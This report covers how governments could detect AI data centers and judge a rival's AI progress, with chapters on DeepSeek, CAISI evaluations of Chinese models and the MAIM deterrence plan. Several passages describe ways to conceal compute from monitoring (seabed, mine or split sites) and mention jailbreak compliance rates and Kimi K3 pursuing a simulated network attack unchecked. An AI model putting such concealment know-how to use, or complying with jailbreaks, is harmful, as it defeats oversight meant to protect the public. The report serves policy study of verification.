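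Horinger has about 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing power, and satellite images explain only part of that gap. Horinger has about 18 percent of Colossus 2's IT power, a ratio analysts can estimate largely from cooling equipment. The rest of the gap comes from the chips. Colossus 2 gets about 1,175 H100-equivalents from each megawatt and Horinger about 475, because Nvidia's recent chips do much more work per unit of electricity than Huawei's. Satellite images don't show the chips, so Epoch AI inferred their number and type partly from Huawei's sales. It also assumed that Huawei was using only about 76 percent of the capacity, the reported share of occupied racks in the surrounding district. If every rack were full, Horinger's share would be nearer 10 percent.

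ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total compute at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. By that estimate, Horinger, one of the country's largest sites, holds about 3 percent. An agency trying to judge China's overall capacity would need to find many other buildings, and smaller ones are harder to recognize.

### The 10-megawatt limit

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites can distinguish data centers from ordinary buildings down to about 10 MW, roughly the power that 10,000 H100s need. A data center of that size fits on about 2,000 square meters of land, but it produces so much heat that it needs tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of buildings that size or smaller, so a row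 of towers beside a small building is suspicious.

Smaller data centers use more ordinary equipment:

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Where else it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly on much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on a roof or concrete pad | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, mid-size offices |
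| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air conditioning on a 12-meter container | Similar units on 43 percent of US commercial buildings |

The evidence for a 10 MW detection limit comes from a program that Joshua Clymer wrote to find data centers in satellite images. It found every site in his sample above 10 MW and missed all four below that size (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW). Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the limit rests on this one open study. The study shows that detection is possible at 10 MW, but its sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so it provides little evidence about a site of 5 or 8 MW. An agency with sharper images might also detect smaller sites.

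A program that finds every data center above 10 MW could still be of limited use if it also flagged many other buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 such data centers worldwide. Suppose an agency scans a million large buildings, including a thousand of these data centers. If the program finds them all but also wrongly flags 1 percent of the other buildings, the agency would have about 11,000 buildings to check, and fewer than one in ten would be a data center above 10 MW. As with the Geiger counter alarms before 1949, the base rate matters as much as the quality of the detector, and the agency would need other evidence to narrow the list.

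Some data centers well above the limit lack the usual signs, though their owners have no reason to hide them. Amazon's standard design has no obvious outdoor cooling fans, yet one building can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips run hotter. In Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, the Chinese company Envision is building a campus planned for up to 800 MW. Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate* reports that the campus has no central chiller plant and that Envision wants its own wind farms to supply more than 60 percent of the electricity for the first two phases. An analyst who relied on chillers and grid records would underestimate such a site, but the wind farms would be easy to see.

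Electricity records have much the same limit as satellite images. A data center draws power steadily around the clock, while most shops and offices use far less at night. But smelters, paper mills and chip factories also do this, so a steady 10 MW load is noticeable but not specific to AI. At 1 MW, hospitals and cold-storage warehouses have similar records, and at 0.1 MW millions of American businesses do. A foreign agency would also need the local utility's cooperation or a way to steal its records, and a site with its own generators might not appear in them.

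### What 10 megawatts can train

A data center at the limit could still train a substantial model. Take 10,000 H100s that can each perform 10^15 operations per second, and assume that training achieves 40 percent of that speed, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data:

- 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second
- 10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^18) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

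The speed of 10^15 operations per second is roughly right for an H100 using 16-bit arithmetic. The chip can perform almost twice as many operations in 8-bit arithmetic, which Epoch AI believes most leading developers now use for training, so the same run could take about two weeks.

For comparison, Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3, released in 2024, on 16,384 H100s. Teague and colleagues cite a 54-day stretch of that run. On the slower assumptions, that stretch comes to about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta reported that the model performed about as well as GPT-4 on a wide range of tasks. Models of that generation could write short programs, translate, summarize documents and answer many exam questions, but could not reliably carry out long tasks on their own.

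Leading developers have since moved far beyond this. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. On the same assumptions, 10,000 H100s would need four years for it, Horinger about six months and Colossus 2 about two weeks. A state that wanted to match the leaders in secret would therefore need a site much larger than 10 MW or years of computing time.

The detection limit is less reassuring if the aim is to stop anyone from reaching a fixed level of ability, because better training methods keep lowering the compute required. If the requirement fell to a third each year, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP today would need about 10^24 after two years, and 1,000 H100s drawing 1 MW could train it in about a month. More efficient chips have a similar effect because the limit is on power, and they fit more compute into each megawatt. Ten megawatts supports about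 12,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 2's efficiency but fewer than 5,000 at Horinger's, so a Huawei site would currently be more conspicuous than an American one with the same compute.

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four set a ceiling on training compute, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. A site at the detection limit would take eight years to exceed the highest ceiling but only three days to exceed the lowest. The proposal with the lowest ceiling would also require monitoring of groups of chips larger than 16 H100s, and no satellite could find 16 chips in an office.

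The size of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. The most advanced projects are therefore becoming easier to see. But it is also becoming possible to match the abilities of slightly older models with computers housed in buildings that nobody would notice.

### Missing chips and hidden sites

Counting chips is another way to look for hidden data centers. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips, so outsiders can estimate how many exist. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them. The other 4.5 million include 1.12 million attributed to China as a whole and 3.36 million with a mixture of other owners.

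Most of those chips are probably in ordinary use. Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists likely owners, including smaller companies, government-backed projects and scientific laboratories. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the remaining chips, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

They treat that number as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound is loose because a million H100s would nearly match Colossus 2, and a site that size would be very hard to hide. The count narrows the possibilities, as it did in the 2025 argument over how many chips the Chinese company DeepSeek had, but it cannot show where any data center is.

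An owner may be able to hide a data center of well over 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they consider the upper end difficult to conceal. They add that there is little research on deliberate concealment.

Teague and colleagues examined the possibility of a data center on the seabed. Microsoft ran a small one off the Orkney Islands from 2018 to 2020, and the Chinese company Highlander has commercial ones off Hainan. Seawater can cool the chips, and submarine cables can deliver enough power, but maintenance is much harder. Over 54 days of Llama 3's training, the cluster had 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours, and many common repairs to such clusters require somebody to unplug a part or clean a cable. Only a rich state willing to accept long delays for secrecy could plausibly train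 a leading model underwater.

No single sensor would reliably find an underwater data center once it was running. In most coastal waters, currents would spread its heat until the change at the surface was smaller than natural variation. Underwater microphones could pick up the hum of its transformers from perhaps 5 to 20 kilometers away, but they would usually have to be inside the host state's territorial waters, and ships and wind farms hum at the same frequencies. Ordinary satellite cameras and radar cannot detect anything at the site's depth.

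An undersea site is easier to spot during construction than after it is finished. Around 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables, and fewer can lay the heavy power cables that a large site would need. Ships carry transponders, and radar satellites can spot vessels that have switched them off. Few shipyards can build the pressure hulls. Monitoring methods work best in combination, and the best chance to find the site is before the cables are in place, though repair ships may still reveal it later.

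Data centers in mines, or in buildings that look like ordinary factories, are a greater worry. Teague and colleagues judge both much more practical than underwater sites, because technicians can reach the machines and deliveries attract little notice. Vibration sensors could help confirm a suspected underground site, but somebody would have to place them nearby, and the owner could dampen the machinery's vibrations.

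A developer could also divide the work among several small sites. Training normally requires chips to exchange results constantly over a fast internal network, which is one reason developers put so many of them in one place, but newer methods need much less communication. Ten sites with 1,000 H100s each would add up to 10,000 chips, yet each site could look like a hospital in its cooling and power use. The sites would have to send each other some data that would stay inside the building in a single data center, and an eavesdropper might be able to detect that traffic.

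Combining detection methods helps most when they fail for different reasons. If three independent methods each had a 50% chance of finding a site, at least one would find it seven times out of eight. But concealment can defeat several methods at once. A site inside an old factory with its own generators would evade both satellite images and electricity records, leaving the monitor to depend on chip sales, tax filings or an employee willing to talk. Employees may matter most as a source on large sites, which need many more workers than small ones.

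### Who is using the chips

A cryptocurrency mine can look like an AI data center in electricity records because both draw power steadily day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 mining sites with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW, the largest of which has 500 MW. Dense cooling may help distinguish AI from older kinds of cloud computing, as it did at Horinger, but it can't distinguish a cloud company's AI service for shops from one for an air force. Distinguishing training from inference would require measurements inside the data center.

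The owner's name reveals little about who uses a data center, because most AI developers rent their chips. Before SpaceX bought it, xAI was the only major company devoted to AI that owned most of the compute it used, according to Epoch AI. Agreements between developers and cloud companies are often secret, so Epoch AI sometimes has a good estimate of a site's size without knowing who uses it or how they share it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers more than 500 systems, warns that a system's location does not establish who uses it, because many customers work remotely.

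The user of a data center can change quickly. In May 2026 Anthropic, a rival AI developer, signed an agreement to use all the compute at SpaceX's first Memphis site, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026). SpaceX still owns the chips, and a satellite image of the cooling equipment would not have revealed the new customer. Outsiders know about the agreement because the companies disclosed it.

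A count of data centers in China also misses chips that Chinese companies rent remotely in other countries. ChinaTalk concludes that smuggling and remote access make it impossible to estimate China's compute precisely. It argues that the US government cannot know how China uses that compute without something like a know-your-customer rule, which would require cloud companies to verify their customers' identities.

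## DeepSeek in 2025: how a rival's progress was misjudged

In December 2024 and January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released two AI models that rivaled the best American ones. DeepSeek published its models, its methods and some of its costs, and the Chinese press had written about it since 2023. Senior officials of both the Biden and the Trump administrations still said the releases had surprised them. DeepSeek's existence was public knowledge, so the case is mainly about how agencies judge a rival's capability and use public information.

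### Two models and a stock market fall

DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, and is based in Hangzhou, in eastern China. It released V3, a general-purpose language model, on 26 December 2024. R1, which followed on 20 January 2025, was V3 with further training in step-by-step reasoning. DeepSeek reported that R1 beat o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, on several tests, and published the weights of V3 and R1 so that others could check. Within days, DeepSeek's chatbot was the most downloaded app in more than 120 countries, according to *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief.

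Investors worried mostly about the low cost of training. DeepSeek put it at less than $6 million for V3, while American companies were spending tens of millions on a model. If good models needed so few chips, Nvidia might sell fewer of them. On 27 January Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, the biggest one-day loss in US stock market history, as 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* recounts. DeepSeek had published the cost figure a month earlier, in V3's technical report.

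### What the $5.6 million paid for

According to that technical report, the final training run used 2,048 H800 chips. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with slower connections between chips, to comply with American export rules. DeepSeek counted the hours that the chips ran and multiplied them by an assumed rent of $2 an hour:

- 2,048 chips × 57 days × 24 hours ≈ 2.8 million chip-hours
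- 2.8 million chip-hours × $2 ≈ $5.6 million
- 2.8 million chip-hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10^24 FLOP

The last line is an estimate that did not come from DeepSeek. It uses the same assumptions about chip speed as the estimate of about 3 × 10^25 FLOP for Meta's Llama 3 in the discussion of data centers. DeepSeek used roughly an eighth as much compute and, according to its own test results, built a better model.

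The $5.6 million covers one training run. DeepSeek stated that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries, the further training that turned V3 into R1, and the hardware. At $30,000 each, the 2,048 chips would have cost about $61 million. At the end of January 2025 SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of several types and had spent about $1.6 billion on servers. The two figures are compatible because DeepSeek's is the rent for a single run, while SemiAnalysis's is an estimate of everything the company had bought. Much of the alarm in January came from comparing that rent with the budgets of whole American companies.

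The legality of the chips was a separate dispute. According to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, a House committee concluded in April 2025 that DeepSeek had built its models at least partly on US-restricted chips.

The V3 run needed only about 2 megawatts, well below the 10-megawatt limit for detection by satellite. The company's whole stock of chips might have drawn tens of megawatts, which would be conspicuous if the chips were all in one place.

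Chinese models may also have gained some of their capability from American ones through distillation, in which a developer sends large numbers of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that on 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of targeting advanced American models for distillation. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*. Distillation leaves traces in the customer records of the American company whose model is being copied, where an agency that spies on foreign countries would not normally look.

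### Whether anyone could have seen it coming

One explanation for the surprise, made by The Cipher Brief, is that the signs were there but nobody had the job of looking for them. Chinese media profiled DeepSeek in 2023, the year it was founded, describing its pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) and its 1,950-square-meter office in Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district. SemiAnalysis had written about it several times. Hangzhou, DeepSeek's home city, had the country's largest program of "computing vouchers", which repay developers up to 250 million yuan a year (about $34 million) for the compute they buy, so analysts who followed Chinese AI policy had a reason to watch the city's companies. Some Pentagon employees were reportedly using DeepSeek's chatbot by the fall of 2024.

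These signs are weaker evidence than they seem in hindsight. Many Chinese startups had flattering profiles and large offices, and every model developer in Hangzhou could apply for the vouchers. If an analyst had raised an alarm over each company with these signs, most of the alarms would have been false.

DeepSeek's own publications were much better evidence. In May 2024 it released V2 with a paper describing a way to cut the memory a model needs while generating text, which V3 also used. In November 2024 it released a public preview of R1. Anyone who tested it would have known that a Chinese company had a working reasoning model two months before investors did.

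The Cipher Brief attributes the neglect to how the agencies are organized. They still devote most of their collection and analysis to traditional military threats, and they treat talking to an American technology company as foreign intelligence collection, so analysts must clear bureaucratic hurdles first. *Memo to the President for Intelligence* (2025), from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank, asked for new collection priorities and regular "net assessments" comparing American and foreign technology. The Cipher Brief's recommendations repeat some of the memo almost word for word, so the two are best read as one argument.

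The other explanation is that a model's capability depends on algorithms and talent, which leave little to observe. The V3 run was small, and 80,000 Hours credits DeepSeek with getting more out of fewer chips. Many of America's leading AI developers were surprised too, even though they had expert staff and no rules against reading about a competitor. If they misjudged DeepSeek, a better-organized agency might have too.

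But DeepSeek had published the algorithms. Its competitors could have read the V2 paper, and some of them probably did. Investors also seem not to have been watching closely, since the cost figure was public for a month before anybody sold shares over it. So the explanation that nobody was looking fits DeepSeek's case better. It would fit much worse for a laboratory that kept its papers and weights private. The small training run, the algorithms and the staff there would all have been hard to see, and the first evidence of capability might have been somebody using the model.

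Nobody outside the government can determine whether the agencies misjudged DeepSeek's progress, because most of what the agencies knew is classified. An analyst may have written a warning that senior officials did not read.

### A watchboard for Chinese research

In *China's Advanced AI Research* (2022), Hannas, Chang and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) had already proposed a method for following Chinese laboratories through open sources. Their "watchboard" would display indicators to warn analysts of important developments. They wrote that the United States had no such system for foreign science and technology.

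They began by listing about 30 Chinese organizations that worked on mainstream machine learning, AI modeled on the brain, or devices that connect brains to computers. They chose organizations for their standing, achievements, published research and declared intentions, as described on Chinese websites they judged reliable. They then built a database of the people, institutions and research, used it as the basis for a prototype of the watchboard, and drew up lists of indicators and keywords. They aimed to record events in Chinese AI and possibly to forecast them.

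DeepSeek did not exist in 2022, so it could not have been on the list. It would have met the criteria soon after its founding, since the 2023 profiles reported its ambitions and its papers followed. Judging its importance among dozens of other entries would have been harder. In 2021 Chinese companies were competing over their models' parameter counts. Alibaba announced a model with a trillion parameters in June, and one with 10 trillion five months later. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion, about a fifteenth as many as Alibaba's larger model. Analysts who ranked laboratories by model size would have ranked DeepSeek low.

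Hannas and colleagues acknowledged this difficulty, writing that advanced AI had no precedents and no metrics for progress, and that they might have overlooked "some transformative development happening in a provincial lab or hiding in plain sight". DeepSeek nearly fit both descriptions. Two of the three fields they proposed to watch did not contribute to the surprise, although nobody could have been sure of that in 2022.

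### Testing the released models

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, a government can measure its capability directly. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does this work. It published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, eight months after the shock, comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model scored higher on almost every benchmark and solved over 20 percent more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. DeepSeek's models were also easier to misuse. When testers used a common trick for getting around a model's restrictions, the most secure DeepSeek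 model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

The September evaluation came with a statement from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that "American AI dominates". The US government promotes American AI, so it is not a neutral judge. The later evaluations are more sober in tone and describe their methods in more detail.

CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro using item response theory, a method from school examinations. It assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability σ(θ − δ). The logistic function σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Fitting this formula to the results of many models on many tasks gives each model a single score, scaled so that every additional 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored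 800 and GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1,260, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind, because it performed like GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own benchmarks put it level with American models only two months old. Some of CAISI's results suggest where the difference came from:

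| Benchmark | Are the questions public? | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (advanced science questions) | Yes | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | Yes | 81% | 74% |
| PortBench (rewriting a program in another language) | No | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract puzzles) | Only to a few outsiders | 79% | 46% |

V4 Pro did much worse on the tasks that its developers could not have seen. They may have tuned the model to the public tests, or the questions may have ended up in its training data. The private tests also measure different skills, so the table doesn't prove either explanation. But CAISI fixed its set of benchmarks before it saw any results, whereas DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report. Analysts who relied on DeepSeek's papers would have put the gap at two months instead of eight. Those papers were enough to show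 in 2024 that DeepSeek was worth watching, but in 2026 they were a poor guide to how far it had come.

CAISI also tested models from Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup. In December 2025 it reported that Kimi K2 Thinking was the strongest Chinese model up to that point, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1. Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, was a bigger step. It surprised Silicon Valley, according to The Korea Times, and the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world. By mid-September newer American models had pushed it down to ninth.

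Governments responded to Kimi K3 much faster than to R1. CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week after the release, before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. The assessment covers only hacking. In one test, models had to turn 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. The leading American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 did complete the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. For a government, Kimi K3's ability to sometimes break into a weakly defended company may matter more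 than how far it trails the leaders, because anyone can download it.

Estimates of the overall gap now fall in a fairly narrow range. 80,000 Hours puts it at an average of six and a half months across dozens of tests. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, cites experts who say three to six months. Tom's Hardware reports that it may have widened to nine months, as the United States closes loopholes that let Chinese companies rent advanced chips abroad and American developers make distillation harder.

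Better data has not stopped people from overestimating China's AI progress. Qian, a scholar at the research center GovAI, argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that many people in Washington "are still living in the DeepSeek shock" and suspect that China has some advantage the benchmarks miss. Qian attributes this to three habits: people mistake ambitions for achievements, resources for useful capabilities, and single examples for the whole picture. All three are ways of misreading indicators. Washington paid too little attention to DeepSeek before January 2025 and may have drawn too many conclusions from that one company since.

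Testing covers only the models a developer releases. Most Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models, which makes testing easy for now, but a company could keep a stronger model for itself or for the state, and CAISI could not test it. Benchmark scores also don't show who uses a model, so they could not have revealed the Chinese military's work with DeepSeek.

### Washington's response

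In April 2025 a House subcommittee held a hearing on DeepSeek. The witnesses listed in *Transcript* (Hendrix and Lennett, 2025) came from three think tanks and a university. The same month, the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party recommended tighter export controls and preparations in case the controls failed, CyberScoop reported.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 addressed the failure to look more directly. It called for the intelligence agencies to work with the Energy Department, CAISI and White House staff to prioritize, collect and share intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects that could affect national security. It also called for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to keep comparing how far the armed forces and security services of the United States and its rivals had adopted AI. This assigned the work on paper, but outsiders can't tell how many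 analysts now do it, because the agencies' staffing is secret.

The plan also gave CAISI the public task of studying Chinese frontier models and publishing evaluations of them "as appropriate", in particular of how closely they followed the Communist Party's talking points. CAISI has had trouble keeping this up. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the party, wrote to Lutnick in August that one head of CAISI had lost the job after four days and another had resigned after three months. Khanna also cited press reports that officials had blocked some of CAISI's assessments. The letter is partisan, but CAISI's own pages support one of its complaints. The December 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking measured censorship and found that the model echoed about 26 percent of party talking points in Chinese and 7 percent in English. The published evaluations of V4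 Pro and Kimi K3 contain no such results.

AI also takes up more space in the agencies' annual threat assessment. The March 2026 edition calls it a "defining technology for the 21st century" and China "the most capable competitor", according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). It attributes China's progress to talent, data, government funding and foreign partnerships. In 2024, these resources would not have distinguished DeepSeek from its Chinese competitors. Defense One also notes that the assessment dropped any meaningful discussion of AI in disinformation and election interference, which had been prominent two years earlier.

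Congress has focused more on foreign spying at American AI laboratories than on what American agencies know about foreign laboratories. On 21 July 2026, five days after the release of Kimi K3, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that Chinese intelligence was targeting American AI companies and that the agencies had fallen behind. H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, said counterterrorism after 2001 had drawn resources away from tracking Chinese espionage. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) adds that the White House has told agencies to help protect American AI but has not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework for AI, as it has for quantum technology. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) contains a section on a counterintelligence office at the Commerce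 Department, also a defensive measure.

In October 2026 President Trump put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new AI task force, as Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported. The task force is called the Super Intelligence Force, after the administration's new name for AI. Clayton, who heads the spy agencies, now leads broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy, according to DiMolfetta's *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (2026). The task force has 120 days to report on topics including cybersecurity, civil liberties and standards for advanced models. Its charter also raises the question of whether AI laboratories should have to tell the government about security breaches, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

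Clayton's position could ease the separation that The Cipher Brief complained of, because one person now oversees the agencies that collect intelligence on foreign AI and talks regularly to the American companies best able to judge it. The task force's early agenda was mostly domestic, however, and none of the tasks that Timothy Frudd of The Epoch Times lists from its first meeting involves tracking foreign laboratories. The task force outlined a plan to carry out the voluntary agreement between the White House and the AI companies, commissioned a study of risks, set up committees and arranged for the Labor Department to report on jobs.

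## A deterrence plan that depends on seeing a rival's project

The misjudgment of DeepSeek had mostly financial consequences. Under a strategy that appeared a few weeks later, a similar mistake could lead one country to attack another's data centers.

The strategy comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) by Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

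### How the threat is supposed to work

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect that a state with sole control of a superintelligence could invent weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might even find a way to neutralize its rivals' nuclear forces. Promises of peaceful use would not reassure those rivals, so they would try to wreck the project before it was finished. They might begin with covert sabotage and go on to open cyberattacks. As a last resort, they could bomb the data centers. Delaney's summary of the plan, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, also includes bombing the energy supply that training depends on. A state that expects this response has less reason to start such a project.

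In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", which they define as fully autonomous AI research and development. Companies already use AI to assist their researchers, but in a recursion AI systems would design their own successors with little human involvement, and each generation would speed up work on the next. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney object that the United States and China are only months apart, so neither is likely to gain a decisive lead. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could turn a lead of months into a far larger one, or produce a system that nobody controls.

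Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation, and no government would fail to notice the attack it was retaliating for. MAIM threatens to strike first, against something unfinished. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. They point out that it would work even if the victim never learned who was responsible, but the attacker needs to know a good deal in advance:

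| Step | What the watching state must know | Question |
|---|---|---|
| A rival starts a project that could lead to superintelligence | That the project exists, and where it is | Existence |
| The project nears the point where AI can do the research alone | How good the models are and how fast they are improving | Capability |
| The watching state decides whether this is a bid for dominance | Whether the chips serve customers or design the next model, and for whom | Use |
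| The watching state sabotages the project | Which sites and networks to hit, and whether the damage stopped the work | Existence and capability |

The rival also has to believe that others would notice its project. A state may fail to deter if it keeps excellent sensors too secret, or succeed with poor sensors that the rival overrates.

### Nothing for a filter to catch

Satellites can help with the first step, at least for large sites. The later steps are harder because a recursion would change who does the research inside a company but might not change its buildings. The Soviet nuclear test of 1949 released debris that no government could have contained, but chips that answered customers' questions one day could run AI systems that do research the next, using about the same power and giving off about the same heat. Customers might notice slower service, but that happens for many reasons.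 If the company didn't release the resulting models, nobody outside could test them.

Even an insider might not know when recursive self-improvement had begun. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which researchers disagreed about whether governments should set "red lines", thresholds that trigger a large response. Supporters also saw problems with the idea. One participant said that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the danger people worry about. Another point from the interviews was that self-improvement is hard to define, because optimizing a compiler (the software that translates programs for a chip) is already a small case of it.

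Jason Ross Arnold's critique, published in AI Frontiers in August 2025, adds several practical difficulties. Progress comes in bursts that may end before an agency can collect and check evidence. At least a dozen American laboratories develop advanced models, some at several sites, so agencies would have many places to watch. MAIM also gives a state that fears sabotage good reason to spread false information that makes its program look less advanced than it is, which hides the progress that its rivals must be able to see for the plan to work.

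Spying could make the tension worse, because an agent who can report on a rival's progress can usually also steal its methods, and the rival cannot tell which the agent came to do.

### Too big to hide and too easy to penetrate

Hendrycks and Khoja replied the following month in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits and which published both sides. They argue that the most advanced projects need billions of dollars of hardware, in data centers so large and hot that a state could not easily put them underground. Spies can find out what satellites miss, they say, because security at most laboratories is "remarkably lax". They add that protecting a project properly would take a lot of time and effort and make its owner much less competitive.

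The first part of this reply agrees with the evidence from Horinger and Colossus 2, where outsiders estimated the scale of projects from cooling equipment. That evidence establishes that the biggest sites exist but provides little information about the others.

The second part is plausible for American companies. According to Newsit's *Κοινή ανακοίνωση OpenAI και Anthropic* (2026), the Financial Times reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below the third of five security levels defined by the research organization RAND. Companies at that level can resist ordinary attacks but not espionage by a foreign state. Arnold thinks Chinese laboratories are much harder to penetrate because they have close ties to a government with few limits on domestic surveillance, although many of them publish their models. If so, China could follow American projects better than the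 United States could follow Chinese ones, and Washington would be more likely to attack by mistake or miss a project.

Good access may also be temporary. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very hard to hack or otherwise sabotage, MAIM would depend solely on the threat of ballistic attack, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening their projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation. They say a rival that hardens its project despite warnings and refuses to negotiate has confirmed its belligerent intentions. But a company that locks down its models to keep out thieves also makes them harder for a foreign government to sabotage, and the two motives look alike from outside.

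The two sides also disagree about how long a recursion would take. David Abecassis, another critic, argues that it could take days to weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months to years. A spy agency would have time to correct its mistakes if the recursion took years, but if it took only a few months, the outcome would depend on how soon the agency noticed.

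Other objections would apply even if states could see each other's projects perfectly. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND point out that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so the threat may not deter it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage would still slow the project and could push its owner toward less risky methods. This is a more modest claim than that the threat of sabotage would deter the state.

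Their broadest reply is that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This seems right, and their proposals include verification measures that would improve visibility. Until states agree on such measures, governments following MAIM would have to act on the evidence their own agencies can collect.

### The cryptographic discoveries of 2026

On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both had told the US government promptly, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates. The discoveries fall well short of superintelligence, but they resemble what MAIM's critics worry about, because software inside private companies had produced something that any spy agency would want. They offer a test of what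 a foreign service could have noticed beforehand.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the government had known for months about AI companies' progress on the mathematics behind encryption. In private conversations that began in the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA) that this progress was much faster than expected. They had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could if they used enough compute. The administration asked them to pause the work. VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did.

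Satellites would have been little use, since testing a model takes the same chips as the companies' other work. Published research was more promising. On 28 July Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks that Claude had helped to find on HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, and on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected systems in use. A foreign analyst who read the paper would have learned that an American company was using its models to look for cryptographic weaknesses and was finding some. That was a good reason to look further, but the paper gave no sign that the companies had found weaknesses in the systems people rely on.

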